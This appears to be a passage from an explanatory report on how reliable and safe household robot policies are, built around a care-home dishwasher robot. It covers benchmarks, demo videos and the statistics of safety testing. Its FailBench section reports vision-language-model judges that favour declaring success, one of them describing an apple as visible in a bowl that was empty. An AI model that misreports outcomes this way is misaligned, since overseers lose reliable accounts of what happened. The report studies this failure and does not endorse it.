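| X-VLA | 50% | 40% | 47% | 28% |

Clutter lowered π0.5's success rate by nine points and its rate of success without a collision by 18 points. In cluttered rooms, about a fifth of its successful runs included a collision. In the larger kitchen, which had a refrigerator and deep cabinets, the share was about two-fifths. If the care home checked only whether each glass had reached the shelf, it would count a run as a success even if the arm had knocked over a jug on the way.

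The first six extra objects did most of the harm, and adding more made little difference. Longer tasks were also riskier. When a task chained two to four skills, such as opening a cabinet, taking something out and closing it, π0.5 succeeded 21 percentage points less often than on single-skill tasks. The share of runs with a collision rose from 19% to 32%, and the additional collisions happened in runs that failed anyway. As with covariate shift, a robot that has drifted into unfamiliar situations is worse at both completing the task and avoiding obstacles.

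The training for all three models in the table included cluttered scenes. To see how much this mattered, Li and colleagues retrained π0.5 on clean scenes only and tested it on 12 of the tasks. It succeeded in 71.2% of runs in clean scenes but only 23.8% in cluttered ones. When they trained it on the same number of cluttered scenes instead, it succeeded in 66.7% of runs in clean scenes and 55.4% in cluttered ones. For a kitchen robot, demonstrations with a full rack are much more useful than demonstrations with a single glass, because the robot can apply most of what it learns from a full rack to a nearly empty one but not the reverse.

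*RoboPRO* and *LIBERO-Plus* differ on two points. In *RoboPRO*, changing the image did no harm on average, while rewording the instructions lowered the models' scores by 6 to 8 points. The first difference is probably due to the size of the image changes. Li and colleagues varied the light, blurred the picture slightly and shifted it by up to five pixels, but they didn't move the camera. The second may be because their models used the instructions more. They also changed the wording more, sometimes replacing "bread" with "the baked item" in a room full of other objects.

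Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, found that adding just one object to a scene can lower a robot's success rate. Their simulated arm had to lift an object, either alone or next to another of the same shape but a different colour. One policy succeeded in 93% of 60 runs without the lookalike and 48% of 60 runs with it. Over 100 runs of each kind, the figures were 91% and 52%. A second policy did no worse with the lookalike present, succeeding in 75% to 80% of runs. The effect of clutter evidently depends on the policy as well as the scene.

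They also built a recovery controller, which can correct a policy's commands without retraining it. Using the demonstrations, it works out from which arm positions the policy should be able to see and recognise its target. Each position x gets a score

h(x) = V(x) × F(x)

V is high when the target is near the middle of the wrist camera's picture and falls to zero when the target leaves the picture. F measures how similar the view would be to those in the demonstrations, as processed by the policy's own vision software. When the policy is about to move the arm out of the high-scoring region, the controller replaces the policy's command with the closest one that keeps the arm inside.

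With the controller, the first policy succeeded in every clean run and in 78% to 80% of the runs with the lookalike. The controller helped even more with objects absent from training, which had cut the policy's success rate from 92% to 51%. It raised the rate back to 90%.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the result as a safety guarantee, but they define safety as the policy achieving the best success rate it can. In clutter, the policy still failed about one run in five. The method doesn't check whether the fingers fit around the object, and it has no general check for hitting other things. It also assumes that nothing hides the target at run time unless it did so in the demonstrations, which is unlikely to hold in a full dishwasher.

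### The same kinds of change on real robots

Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, compared four models on a real two-armed robot. Its tasks were to wipe a dish, put a sponge in a pot, unzip a laptop bag and fold a pair of shorts. Each model tried every task in three settings, and these are its average success rates:

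| Model | Familiar objects in familiar places | Familiar objects in random places | New objects in random places |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| ACT | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| RDT-1B | 13.5% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

The paper reports that each model made 50 attempts at each task in each setting. That can't be true for every result, because 50 attempts can only give even percentages, and the paper includes some odd ones, such as 87% and 67%. The large differences in the table are probably reliable, but differences of a few points are not.

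The dish is the most instructive case for the care home. With the dish in its usual place, ACT succeeded 86% of the time and π0 87%, so there was nothing to choose between them. With the dish in a random place, ACT fell to 36%, while π0 still managed 85%. With new dishes, π0 succeeded 81% of the time but took 34 seconds on average instead of 15. (The dish was a paper plate, so the test could not show how often either model would have broken china.)

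Many failures came from small errors. In the random placements, RDT-1B and OpenVLA-OFT brought the gripper to roughly the right spot about 80% of the time but then failed the task because the gripper was slightly misaligned, in some cases by less than 1 cm. Other failures were unrelated to precision, as when a robot told to put the sponge in the pot started its dish-wiping routine.

Changing the objects' positions hurt π0's performance much less here than *LIBERO-Plus* would suggest, possibly because Zhang and colleagues deliberately varied those positions in their demonstrations. But they kept the overhead light constant and the tabletop white, so their results don't test the simulated findings about light and background.

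Ahmed and colleagues also tried their two policies on a real arm, which had to pick up a sweet and drop it into a bin. Adding three extra sweets made little difference. The first policy succeeded in 55% to 62% of runs without them and 50% to 60% with them, and the second in 65% to 70% either way. With new objects on the table, the first policy fell from 62% to 52% and the second from 68% to 48%. The recovery controller raised both to 84%. These figures come from batches of 20 to 50 runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The real task also differed from the simulated one, so the comparison doesn't show that clutter matters less in reality.

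Real surroundings can also change without anybody intending it. During one of Humanoid's training runs, something in the surroundings made the task easier, and the robot's average score rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. The company could tell that the training had achieved nothing because it had also been running the old, untrained version of the policy in about 10% of attempts, and that version's score had risen just as much. The change could equally have made the task harder. If the care home's robot does better in its second month than in its first, the manager can't tell whether a software update helped unless the old version has been running alongside the new one.

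### How much broad pretraining helps

π0 had learned from thousands of hours of varied robot data before being adapted to the tasks, while ACT was trained from scratch, so the contrast between them suggests that broad pretraining helps. But RDT-1B and OpenVLA-OFT also had broad pretraining, and they did much worse than ACT with everything in its usual place. Those two may have been at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues adapted each of them to all the tasks at once but adapted π0 to each task separately.

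Rivière and Denain illustrate the benefit of pretraining with a larger comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, which adapted a pretrained model and compared it with specialist models that had each learned a single task. In 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, the pretrained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks. Rivière and Denain think the strongest sign that pretraining helps, though, is that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model.

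Toyota's comparison is good evidence that pretraining helps, but a model can beat a specialist and still be far too unreliable for a kitchen. Pretraining on robot data also isn't the only way to make a model robust. *ΔWAM* achieved the best total in its comparison on the altered LIBERO scenes without large-scale pretraining of that kind.

Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026) argue in *χ₀* that the main obstacle to reliability is a mismatch between the demonstrations, what the policy learns from them, and what the robot encounters when it runs. They trained their robots on 20 hours of demonstrations, plus corrections for situations the robot had got itself into. They report that the robots then flattened, folded and hung clothes for 24 hours without stopping, with a success rate nearly 250% higher than that of π0.5. They note that the mismatch often shows up in how many retries a robot needs, and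 not in its success rate. Retries matter more when handling a glass than a shirt, because each one could break the glass.

### How long a robot runs before it needs help

Most success rates come from separate attempts, with a person resetting the scene before each one. In the care home, nobody will reset the rack after every pick, so the robot has to start from wherever the last pick left things. A bowl it has nudged can then get in the way of the next pick.

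*Habilis-β* (2026), a paper by the company Tommoro Robotics, proposes running the robot continuously and counting how often a person has to step in. The mean time between interventions is the total running time divided by the number of interventions. In its tests, the company counted an intervention whenever the robot exceeded the time limit for a task or an operator had to stop it. The paper uses this measure alongside the number of tasks completed per hour.

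A humanoid did a logistics task in this way for an hour under each of two models:

| | Habilis-β | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 82.7% | 19.6% |
| Tasks completed per hour | 124 | 19 |
| Mean time between interventions | 137 seconds | 46 seconds |

The developer of the winning model made this comparison, but even the better result means about 26 interventions an hour. If the same share of attempts needed intervention, a robot making 80 picks a day would need help about 14 times, so a carer would save little time by leaving the dishwasher to it.

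The two measures need to be read together because a slow robot can look reliable. If each attempt takes t seconds and a share p of attempts ends in an intervention, the mean time between interventions is t/p. Habilis-β made about 150 attempts in the hour, or one every 24 seconds, and about 17.5% of them needed an intervention. Its mean time between interventions was therefore 24/0.175, or about 137 seconds. If the robot worked at half the speed and failed just as often per attempt, this figure would double to 274 seconds, although the robot would be no better at the task. For a fixed job such as two loads a day, the number of interventions per load is more informative.

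A robot can run for a long time without intervention and still make mistakes. In DYNA's 24-hour napkin-folding run, nobody had to intervene, but the success rate was 99.4%, so about five of the roughly 850 napkins were failures. A robot that chipped a glass and carried on would also record no intervention. By contrast, a robot that stops and calls somebody whenever it is unsure has a short time between interventions, but it may be safer. Neither the success rate nor the time between interventions can replace a count of harmful events. How many hours of running a safety claim would need is a separate statistical question.

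### What the reliable settings have in common

Rivière and Denain argue that robots work well where the surroundings are controlled or forgiving. Warehouse owners can design the building around the machine. Vulcan always faces the same kind of storage pod, and DYNA's commercial robots fold towels and napkins for business customers, so one item is much like the next. In a home, however, people buy new pans and leave things in different places.

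The jobs robots do reliably are also simple. Picking an item from one container and putting it into another is a short task with one main way to fail at each step, and a mistake with one item doesn't carry over to the next. Cooking is at the other extreme, because a mistake in timing can't be undone.

Companies, however, deploy robots where they expect them to succeed, so a list of successful deployments can't show by itself that fixed surroundings or simple tasks make robots reliable. The controlled tests are better evidence because the researchers varied the scene and kept the robot the same. Moved objects and clutter lowered the success of most of the policies tested. Success also dropped on tasks that chain several skills, which suggests that robots are more reliable at simple tasks, although the chained tasks differed in more than their length.

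Human help keeps a failure from stopping the work, though it doesn't make any single attempt more likely to succeed. Vulcan calls a person in the rare cases when it can't handle an item. Loki Robotics, which makes cleaning robots, says that its machines have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but that many unusual situations required a person to take control remotely. A robot described as "autonomous" may therefore have someone available to help all day, so a buyer should ask how often that person intervenes.

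Vulcan also works in a zone without people, so even an excellent record there would provide very little evidence of how safely a similar arm would move near residents.

The care home's kitchen has some of these advantages. The manager can keep the dishwasher and shelves in place, keep the lighting constant, buy one type of tumbler and let the robot leave anything it doesn't recognise. Staff are nearby, though they may be helping a resident when the robot calls for help. But the contents of the rack will differ with every load, with glasses leaning on bowls and a knife wherever somebody dropped it. The manager could ask staff to load glasses only in the top rack and keep knives out. That would make the robot's task easier, but its reliability would then depend on everyone following the rule after every meal.

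## What a demonstration shows, and how much testing a safety claim needs

Before the care home buys a robot, the manager will probably watch one unload a dishwasher, either in a video or in the supplier's showroom. If it goes well, the manager may reason like this:

1. The robot unloaded that dishwasher.
2. Anyone who can unload one dishwasher can unload another.
3. So the robot can unload ours.

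This would be perfectly good reasoning about a new kitchen assistant.

### Performance and competence

In an essay on why people make bad predictions about AI, Brooks (2017) distinguishes performance, which is how well someone does a particular task, from competence, which is their ability across related tasks. People estimate each other's competence from performance all the time. If a stranger in a foreign city gives a visitor sensible directions in the visitor's own language, the visitor may also ask how to pay on the bus. If a hardware store employee sends a customer to the garden tools for an electrical fitting, the customer won't ask that employee where the bathroom fixtures are.

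These guesses usually work because people who can do one task can generally do similar ones. A kitchen assistant who can unload the showroom's dishwasher has spent years handling cups and glasses of many shapes in different kitchens. An adult who can take a glass out of a rack could almost certainly still do it if somebody moved the glass 10 cm to the left.

Robots often do a task well in one setting and much worse in another. ACT and π0 wiped a dish equally well in its usual place, but when Zhang and colleagues moved the dish, ACT did far worse while π0's performance hardly changed. Brooks complains that when people hear a robot has done a task, they assume it can do everything a person who did that task could do.

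His own example is now out of date. In 2017, software could correctly label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" but could not answer questions such as whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Today's vision-language models can answer them. Broad training evidently gives machines a wider range of abilities than they used to have, and π0's result with the moved dish may be another example. But the manager can't infer from experience with people which abilities a particular robot has, so somebody has to test for them.

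A demonstration proves that the robot can do the task at least once, which is useful in a hazard analysis. If a developer has left knives out of the analysis on the assumption that the robot can't pick them up, one video of it lifting a knife refutes that assumption. The same video is very weak evidence that the robot usually holds knives safely.

### What a video can leave out

A video may not even prove that the robot did the task the way it appears to. If the robot fumbles a glass twice and lifts it on the third try, an editor can cut the first two attempts. Someone may have reset the rack between shots to match the training data exactly. A person off camera may be controlling the arm remotely, in which case the video is good evidence about the arm and gripper but no evidence about the learned policy.

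Or the company may have published its best take. Figure's dishwasher video shows 61 consecutive actions in four minutes. If each action had a 95% chance of success, the robot would complete all 61 about once in 23 takes (0.95⁶¹ ≈ 0.044), which would require at most about an hour and a half of filming. Nothing suggests that Figure did this, but the video would look the same if it had.

Brooks mentions that search engines have a similar advantage. They offer several results and let the user pick, so the best one doesn't have to come first. With a robot video, the company picks before anyone sees it.

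A live demonstration rules out video editing, but a hidden operator could still be controlling the robot, or someone could have carefully arranged the rack. The manager could learn more by bringing the care home's own glasses, loading the rack personally, and asking to see every attempt the robot makes that afternoon.

### One faultless load

Suppose the robot then unloads all 40 items without a mistake. If it succeeds with probability s on each item, and the items are independent, the chance of a faultless load is s⁴⁰. The last column of this table is for the care home's 730 loads a year:

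| Success rate per item | Chance of a faultless load | Loads a year with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 636 |
| 99% | 67% | 242 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 29 |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 3 |

A robot that succeeds 99% of the time would pass this test two times out of three. One that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails a tenth as often, but is only 1.4 times as likely to produce a faultless load. One load therefore does very little to help the manager tell the two robots apart.

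### The rule of three

To find out how much a run without failures proves, let p be the chance of failure on each item. The chance of handling n items without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a run is the one that would have produced it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

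p ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of about 3/n. A robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all n trials without a failure.

For the 40 items in the showroom, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 7.2%. Although the robot handled every item correctly, the manager still can't rule out that it fails on about three items per load.

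| Claimed failure rate | Items needed without a failure | Time at 80 items a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 weeks |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 year |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 103 years |

Most failures only mean that a carer has to put away a cup. The last row, one in a million, is meant for harmful releases, in which the robot lets go of something and it injures somebody. If 1,000 care homes each bought a dishwasher robot, the robots would handle about 29 million items a year, so even at one harmful release per million items they would injure somebody about 29 times a year.

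The figures also assume that the test ends with no harmful releases. If one occurs, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the supplier has to test 4.7 million items in total without another.

Hours are a better unit than items for testing an arm that could hit somebody at any moment. To show that the arm has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a supplier needs about three million hours without such a failure, or 342 years for one robot running continuously. For systems that act only when something else has become unsafe, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests using the probability of failure on demand instead. For the function that stops the arm when a resident approaches, the tester would count approaches.

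All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, but repeated trials with the same objects are not. Suppose a supplier picks 30 types of glass at random from everything on the market and has the robot lift each type 100 times without a failure. Treating these lifts as 3,000 independent trials puts the failure rate below 0.1%. But if the robot handles some types perfectly and always drops others, the supplier has effectively run only 30 trials, one for each type. The robot could then be one that always drops up to about 10% of the types on the market.

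### What engineers concluded about aircraft and cars

Aircraft engineers encountered this problem long ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average, or 1.1 million years, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an expected 114 years.

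They also examined whether engineers could reach the target by finding and fixing bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to reveal the bugs that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in test data from a command-and-control system. By the time the mean time to failure reached about 290 units of running time, testing had taken 22 times that long. By the time it reached about 1,050 units, testing had taken about 70 times that long.

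Littlewood and Strigini also worked out that somebody who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, they would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but notes that it is very hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

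The best-known calculation for self-driving cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. It starts from the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, as the rule of three predicts. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, so cars that had fatal accidents at the American rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.

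Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without any could be enough to support a claim about those. But Kalra and Paddock call that a theoretical minimum, since real cars do crash, and they conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about either deaths or injuries. Driverless fleets have since driven far more than the 1.3 million miles that Google's test cars had covered by 2015. In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied Waymo's driverless cars, which had covered about 50 million miles in the study period. The Drive reports that they crashed less often per mile than human drivers. Fifty million is under a fifth of the mileage Kalra and Paddock asked for, but Waymo was adding to it quickly. In Phoenix alone, its annual driverless mileage grew from 70,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. A large commercial fleet can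 eventually drive enough miles to support a claim about deaths, but it has to carry passengers before it reaches that mileage.

Waymo is also the only company that volunteers these mileages. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that companies have to report crashes but not miles, so nobody can work out how often other companies' cars crash. Similarly, a care home can't work out how often a supplier's robots injure people if the supplier lists every injury but not the number of items its robots have handled.

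### Running the test faster

A kitchen robot is in one way easier to test than a flight computer, because it works much more slowly. A flight computer may handle ten or more inputs every second, while the care home's robot handles only 80 items a day. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a very slow system if each test is quick. A supplier could run the robot non-stop in a laboratory. At 30 seconds an item, three million items would take one robot just under three years and ten robots about three and a half months.

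That is expensive but possible, though somebody has to reload the racks, and the laboratory has to resemble the kitchen. Butler and Finelli add that somebody also has to decide whether each result is correct, which can take longer than the test itself. Checking three million items at only five seconds each would take one person more than 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work.

Littlewood and Strigini also note that not every system has to meet aviation's standards. Where people already make many mistakes, as in surgery, a moderately reliable robot can reduce the risk. Carers also drop glasses, and a care home that knew how often this injured residents might accept a less demanding target than one in a million. But few kitchens record how often their staff cause such injuries.

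### Counting evidence from elsewhere

The rule of three ignores everything the supplier knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis starts with an estimate based on earlier evidence and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach. In a simple version of their model, the chance that a system runs for another t hours without failing is

(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the number of failure-free hours in the test, and b is the earlier evidence, expressed in failure-free hours. The chance is 50% when t equals b + t₀. To claim a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, an assessor would need to start with evidence equivalent to 999,000 hours. The test contributes a thousandth of the total, so the safety claim depends almost entirely on what the assessor believed beforehand.

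Relevant earlier evidence can still save a lot of testing. Suppose the robot has handled two million items in other care homes without a harmful release. If all of those count, the supplier needs only another million, which 35 kitchens could provide in a year. If the assessor counts each earlier item as only a tenth of an item, because those homes use plastic beakers, the supplier needs 2.8 million more. There is no agreed way to choose between these weightings. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that no convincing measure of similarity between software products existed.

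A supplier might also point to its record with other models. Under the same sort of analysis, if all n earlier products met their targets, the 
chance that the next one will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight is a good record for a company, but it gives a 90% chance of success for the new robot, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that it will miss its target.

Software updates cause the most trouble for this approach. The old version handled the two million items. Even a fix for a known fault can introduce a new one, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired software for a long time. Retraining a learned policy to handle wine glasses better may also change how it grips mugs, so an engineer can't easily identify behaviour that the update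 has left unchanged. If the supplier updates the software every month, hardly any version will stay in use long enough to build up a record.

### Staging the dangerous moments

A tester can save far more time by staging dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Suppose that a wet glass catches on a prong once in every 10,000 picks, and that harmful releases happen only then. If a fraction q of these snags lead to a harmful release, the robot's overall rate is q/10,000. To keep this below one in a million, q has to be below 1 in 100. The tester can show that with 300 staged snags and no harmful release, instead of three million ordinary picks. If there were ten such situations, each equally rare, 300 faultless trials of each would be enough, or 3,000 in total.

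This saving depends on knowing every situation that matters and how often each one occurs. The tester in effect assumes that the robot never causes a harmful release in any other situation, and three thousand staged trials provide no evidence for that. In Tempe, Uber's designers had not provided for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, so a test programme based on their list of situations could easily have left out such crossings too.

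Distribution shift can also change the frequencies. If the care home buys taller glasses that snag once in 100 picks, the same q gives a rate 100 times as high, although the robot is no worse. The tests have to start again after a software update, but repeating 3,000 trials is at least realistic, so staged tests suit software that changes often much better than a record built up over years of use does.

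Some engineers try to avoid the problem of frequencies by testing under conditions harsher than any in normal use. A shelf that holds 100 kg will hold 20 kg. Littlewood and Strigini warn that such tests don't give the same assurance for software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of events and not when some measurable stress gets too high. The argument works in part for a robot, since a gripper strong enough for a heavy wet glass is strong enough for a light dry one. But a policy that handles a crowded rack may still fail on a single glass of an unfamiliar colour.

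### Simulation checked against real robots

A single computer can simulate three million picks in 35 days, at one second each, without breaking any real glasses. But simulators have trouble with friction and deformation, as Billard and Kragic warned, and those determine whether a wet glass slips.

A more careful method uses real robots to correct the simulator. Researchers run the policy many times in simulation, then repeat some of those runs on a real robot with the same objects in the same places. They estimate the real success rate as

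simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result)

where each result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the average covers only the repeated runs. Suppose the robot succeeds in 92% of 100,000 simulated runs. Researchers repeat 200 of them for real. In 12, the robot succeeds in simulation but fails in reality, and in two the reverse happens. The average difference is −5 points, so the corrected estimate is 87%.

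This estimate is about as precise as one from 335 real runs, so the simulator saved the researchers 135 real runs. The saving depends on whether the simulated and real robots tend to fail in the same runs. If their failures were unrelated, the simulator would save no real runs, however many simulated runs it produced.

Calibration hardly helps with rare harm. If no harmful release occurs in the 200 real runs, by the rule of three up to 1.5% of real runs could still end in a harmful release that the simulator misses. To show that such misses occur in fewer than one in a million runs, researchers would need three million real runs, which is the testing that simulation was meant to replace. Calibrated simulation is therefore good for comparing policies and finding faults, but it can't support a one-in-a-million claim unless there is independent reason to trust the simulator's physics.

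The correction is also valid only for the policy and conditions that researchers used to measure it. After an update, the robot may use a new grip that works in the simulator only because simulated rims don't chip. The company can rerun the simulation overnight, but it also has to repeat the real runs to remeasure the correction.

Simulated results can also be too pessimistic. In the *LIBERO-Plus* simulations, for example, moving the objects hurt π0's performance much more than it did on Zhang and colleagues' real robot. A pessimistic error is safer than an optimistic one, but nobody could have known which kind this was without running the real robot.

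### Too few runs, and unreliable judges

Research teams usually work with far smaller samples than any of these. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), citing a 2025 paper by Badithela and colleagues, reports that researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials. If a robot succeeds in all 20, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 14%. If one policy succeeds in 16 of 20 trials and another in 18, the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are 56% to 94% and 68% to 99%, so the second may not be better. Researchers need about 200 trials of each policy to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 80% and 90%.

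The numbers are small partly because a person has to judge each attempt. In RoboArena, evaluators at seven institutions compared seven policies over 600 attempts without knowing which policy was which. In ManipulationNet, a central committee verifies every performance a team submits. To save this work, many groups now show the recording and the instruction to a vision-language model and ask whether the robot succeeded. They use its answers to score policies, choose training data and reward robots during reinforcement learning.

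*FailBench* tests how good these judges are. Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated, and kept each source's recorded verdicts. They then asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded and scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes a model recognises and the share of failures it recognises. A judge that guesses scores 0.5.

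The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. It dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. Scores depended mainly on what the models had to see. Several did well when they only had to notice which object had moved, but no model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depended on parts making contact. When shown 30 staged failures in household kitchens, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 in one run and 17 in another with different settings.

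Five of the 13 models were built to detect robot failures. All five scored lower than the general models they were based on, although two of the differences were negligible. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in that earlier test were failures, so a model could score about as well by calling every attempt a failure. In a sample of 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source, RoboFAC-7B rejected all the failures but also 28 of the successes.

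The stronger models tended to make the opposite mistake. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one of them, Gemma 4 31B, and found that it usually treated unclear cases as successes. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's output described the apple as clearly visible in the empty bowl. In another, one camera seems to show some grapes in the gripper while two others show them still on the table, and the model relied on the first camera. The researchers looked at only a small share of the errors, without a fixed procedure, so these examples don't show how common each mistake is.

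Simple remedies helped only a little. Cropping the picture to the part that decided the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78. Four of the sources had also recorded force or sound. The judges did not receive these recordings, which might well help them detect contact.

*FailBench* also provides some evidence about simulation. The 13 judges ranked almost the same overall on simulated attempts as on real ones, with a correlation of 0.95 between the rankings, but their scores were closer together in simulation. On one of the two simulated sources, the judge that did best overall scored below one that averaged only 0.68 on real robots. A company that used only that source to choose a judge could pick the wrong one.

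A judge with a score of 0.77 is not accurate enough to measure how often a reliable robot fails. Suppose the judge recognises 95% of successes and 59% of failures, which averages 0.77. If the kitchen robot handles 10,000 items and succeeds with 99% of them, the judge correctly labels 59 of the 100 failures but also labels 495 of the 9,900 successes as failures. The robot then appears to fail 5.5% of the time instead of 1%. About nine in ten of the reported failures are false alarms, and 41 real failures are missed.

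A glass shattering on the floor should be easier to recognise than a badly inserted part, so a judge may do better on harmful releases than on failures in general. But this needs testing, since *FailBench* covers only arms with two-jawed grippers working at tables. If the judge still noticed only 59% of harmful releases, the upper bound would rise from 3/n to 3/(0.59n), and the test would have to grow from three million items to about 5.1 million. People would also have to review about 250,000 false alarms to confirm that they were false.

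## From a failed grasp to an injury

Most of the failures counted so far would not hurt anyone. To judge how dangerous the robot is, the manager has to find out which failures could injure someone and whether the robot could do so without failing.

### Unreliable and harmless, reliable and dangerous

A robot that drops one in four of the home's towels while folding them is unreliable, but the worst likely outcome is that a resident trips over a towel before anyone picks it up.

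Suppose instead that the dishwasher robot drops one knife in 1,000. Its 99.9% success rate would be excellent even for a warehouse robot. But if the kitchen uses ten knives a day, the robot drops three or four a year, and any of them could land on somebody's foot.

A robot can also hurt someone while completing its task. If the arm hits a resident in the face while carrying a plate and then puts the plate on the correct shelf, the placement still counts as a success. Something similar may have happened in Goseong, where, by one official's account, the robot correctly detected a box that a man was holding.

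Finally, a robot can avoid accidents by refusing to work. If it leaves everything in the rack, it never drops a knife, but that is no evidence of how safely it would handle one. A carer then has to do the unloading and take on whatever risk that involves. Stopping halfway through a pick may also be unsafe, because a robot that freezes with a knife in its gripper leaves the blade sticking out over the worktop.

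### Scoring safety separately from success

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated test that can distinguish these cases. It has 200 household tasks, each with its own safety rules. In some, the arm has to take an item from among crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In others, it has to close a jar before lifting it. A program checks the rules, written as logical formulas, against the simulated objects' positions and contacts at every step, instead of relying on a vision-language model to judge a video. The test lets the robot continue after a violation, so a run can break a rule and still succeed.

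Each run ends in one of four ways:

| | No rule broken | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Task completed** | Safe success | Unsafe success |
| **Task not completed** | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |

The main score is the share of runs that end in safe success. The researchers also record whether the robot engaged with the task, meaning that some part of the arm touched a task-relevant object.

Four vision-language-action models trained only on demonstrations that completed the task without breaking a rule still broke a rule in 6% to 21% of their successful runs. Two of them, π0 and π0.5, completed almost the same share of tasks (32.0% and 31.8%), but π0 broke a rule in 23.8% of all its runs and π0.5 in 17.5%. A buyer who compared only their success rates would have no reason to prefer either.

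Three of the models could also attempt the tasks before this training. They broke no rule in 78% to 83% of runs, which looks respectable until one sees that they completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. Between half and four-fifths of their apparently safe runs were ones in which the arm never touched a relevant object. To see how much inactivity flatters a robot, one can split the violation rate in two:

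share of runs with a violation = share of runs in which the robot engages × share of engaged runs with a violation

For π0.5, the figures were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the robot engaged | 41% | 84% |
| Engaged runs with a violation | 54% | 21% |
| All runs with a violation | 22.3% | 17.5% |

π0.5 became so much more careful that its violations fell even though it engaged twice as often. The other two models also became more careful once they engaged, but they engaged so much more that their violations rose overall. For π0 the share of runs with a violation went from 16.7% to 23.8%, and for SmolVLA, a smaller model, from 16.8% to 37.3%.

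The care home needs both the rate among engaged runs, which shows how carefully the robot handles things, and the overall rate, which shows how many accidents to expect. If a software update makes the robot engage more often, the kitchen could end up with more broken glasses even though the robot handles each glass better than before.

Telling the robot the safety rule doesn't reliably reduce violations. When Peng and colleagues added the rule to π0.5's instructions in plain English, during both training and testing, the share of engaged runs without a violation rose from 61% to 74% on the jar tasks but fell from 70% to 62% on tasks with stacked objects. More demonstrations of the same kind didn't solve the problem either. On tasks that involved putting an object in a drawer, no trained model reached 2% safe success.

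*ManiGuard* measures spills, topples and steps done in the wrong order, and its rules concern objects, not people. It counts a run as safe if the run broke none of these rules, even if something happened that the rules don't cover. The researchers also repeated some of the tasks on a real arm, in 12 pairs of matched conditions with 30 real and 30 simulated runs each. Success rates in simulation and reality were strongly correlated (0.91), as were rates of safe success (0.88), but violation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09). Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring, since a human operator judged the real runs, but for now simulated violation rates are not a sound basis for estimating risk in a real kitchen.

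### What turns a dropped knife into an injury

Risk combines how severe a harm would be with how probable it is. Under the machinery safety standard ISO 12100, that probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm.

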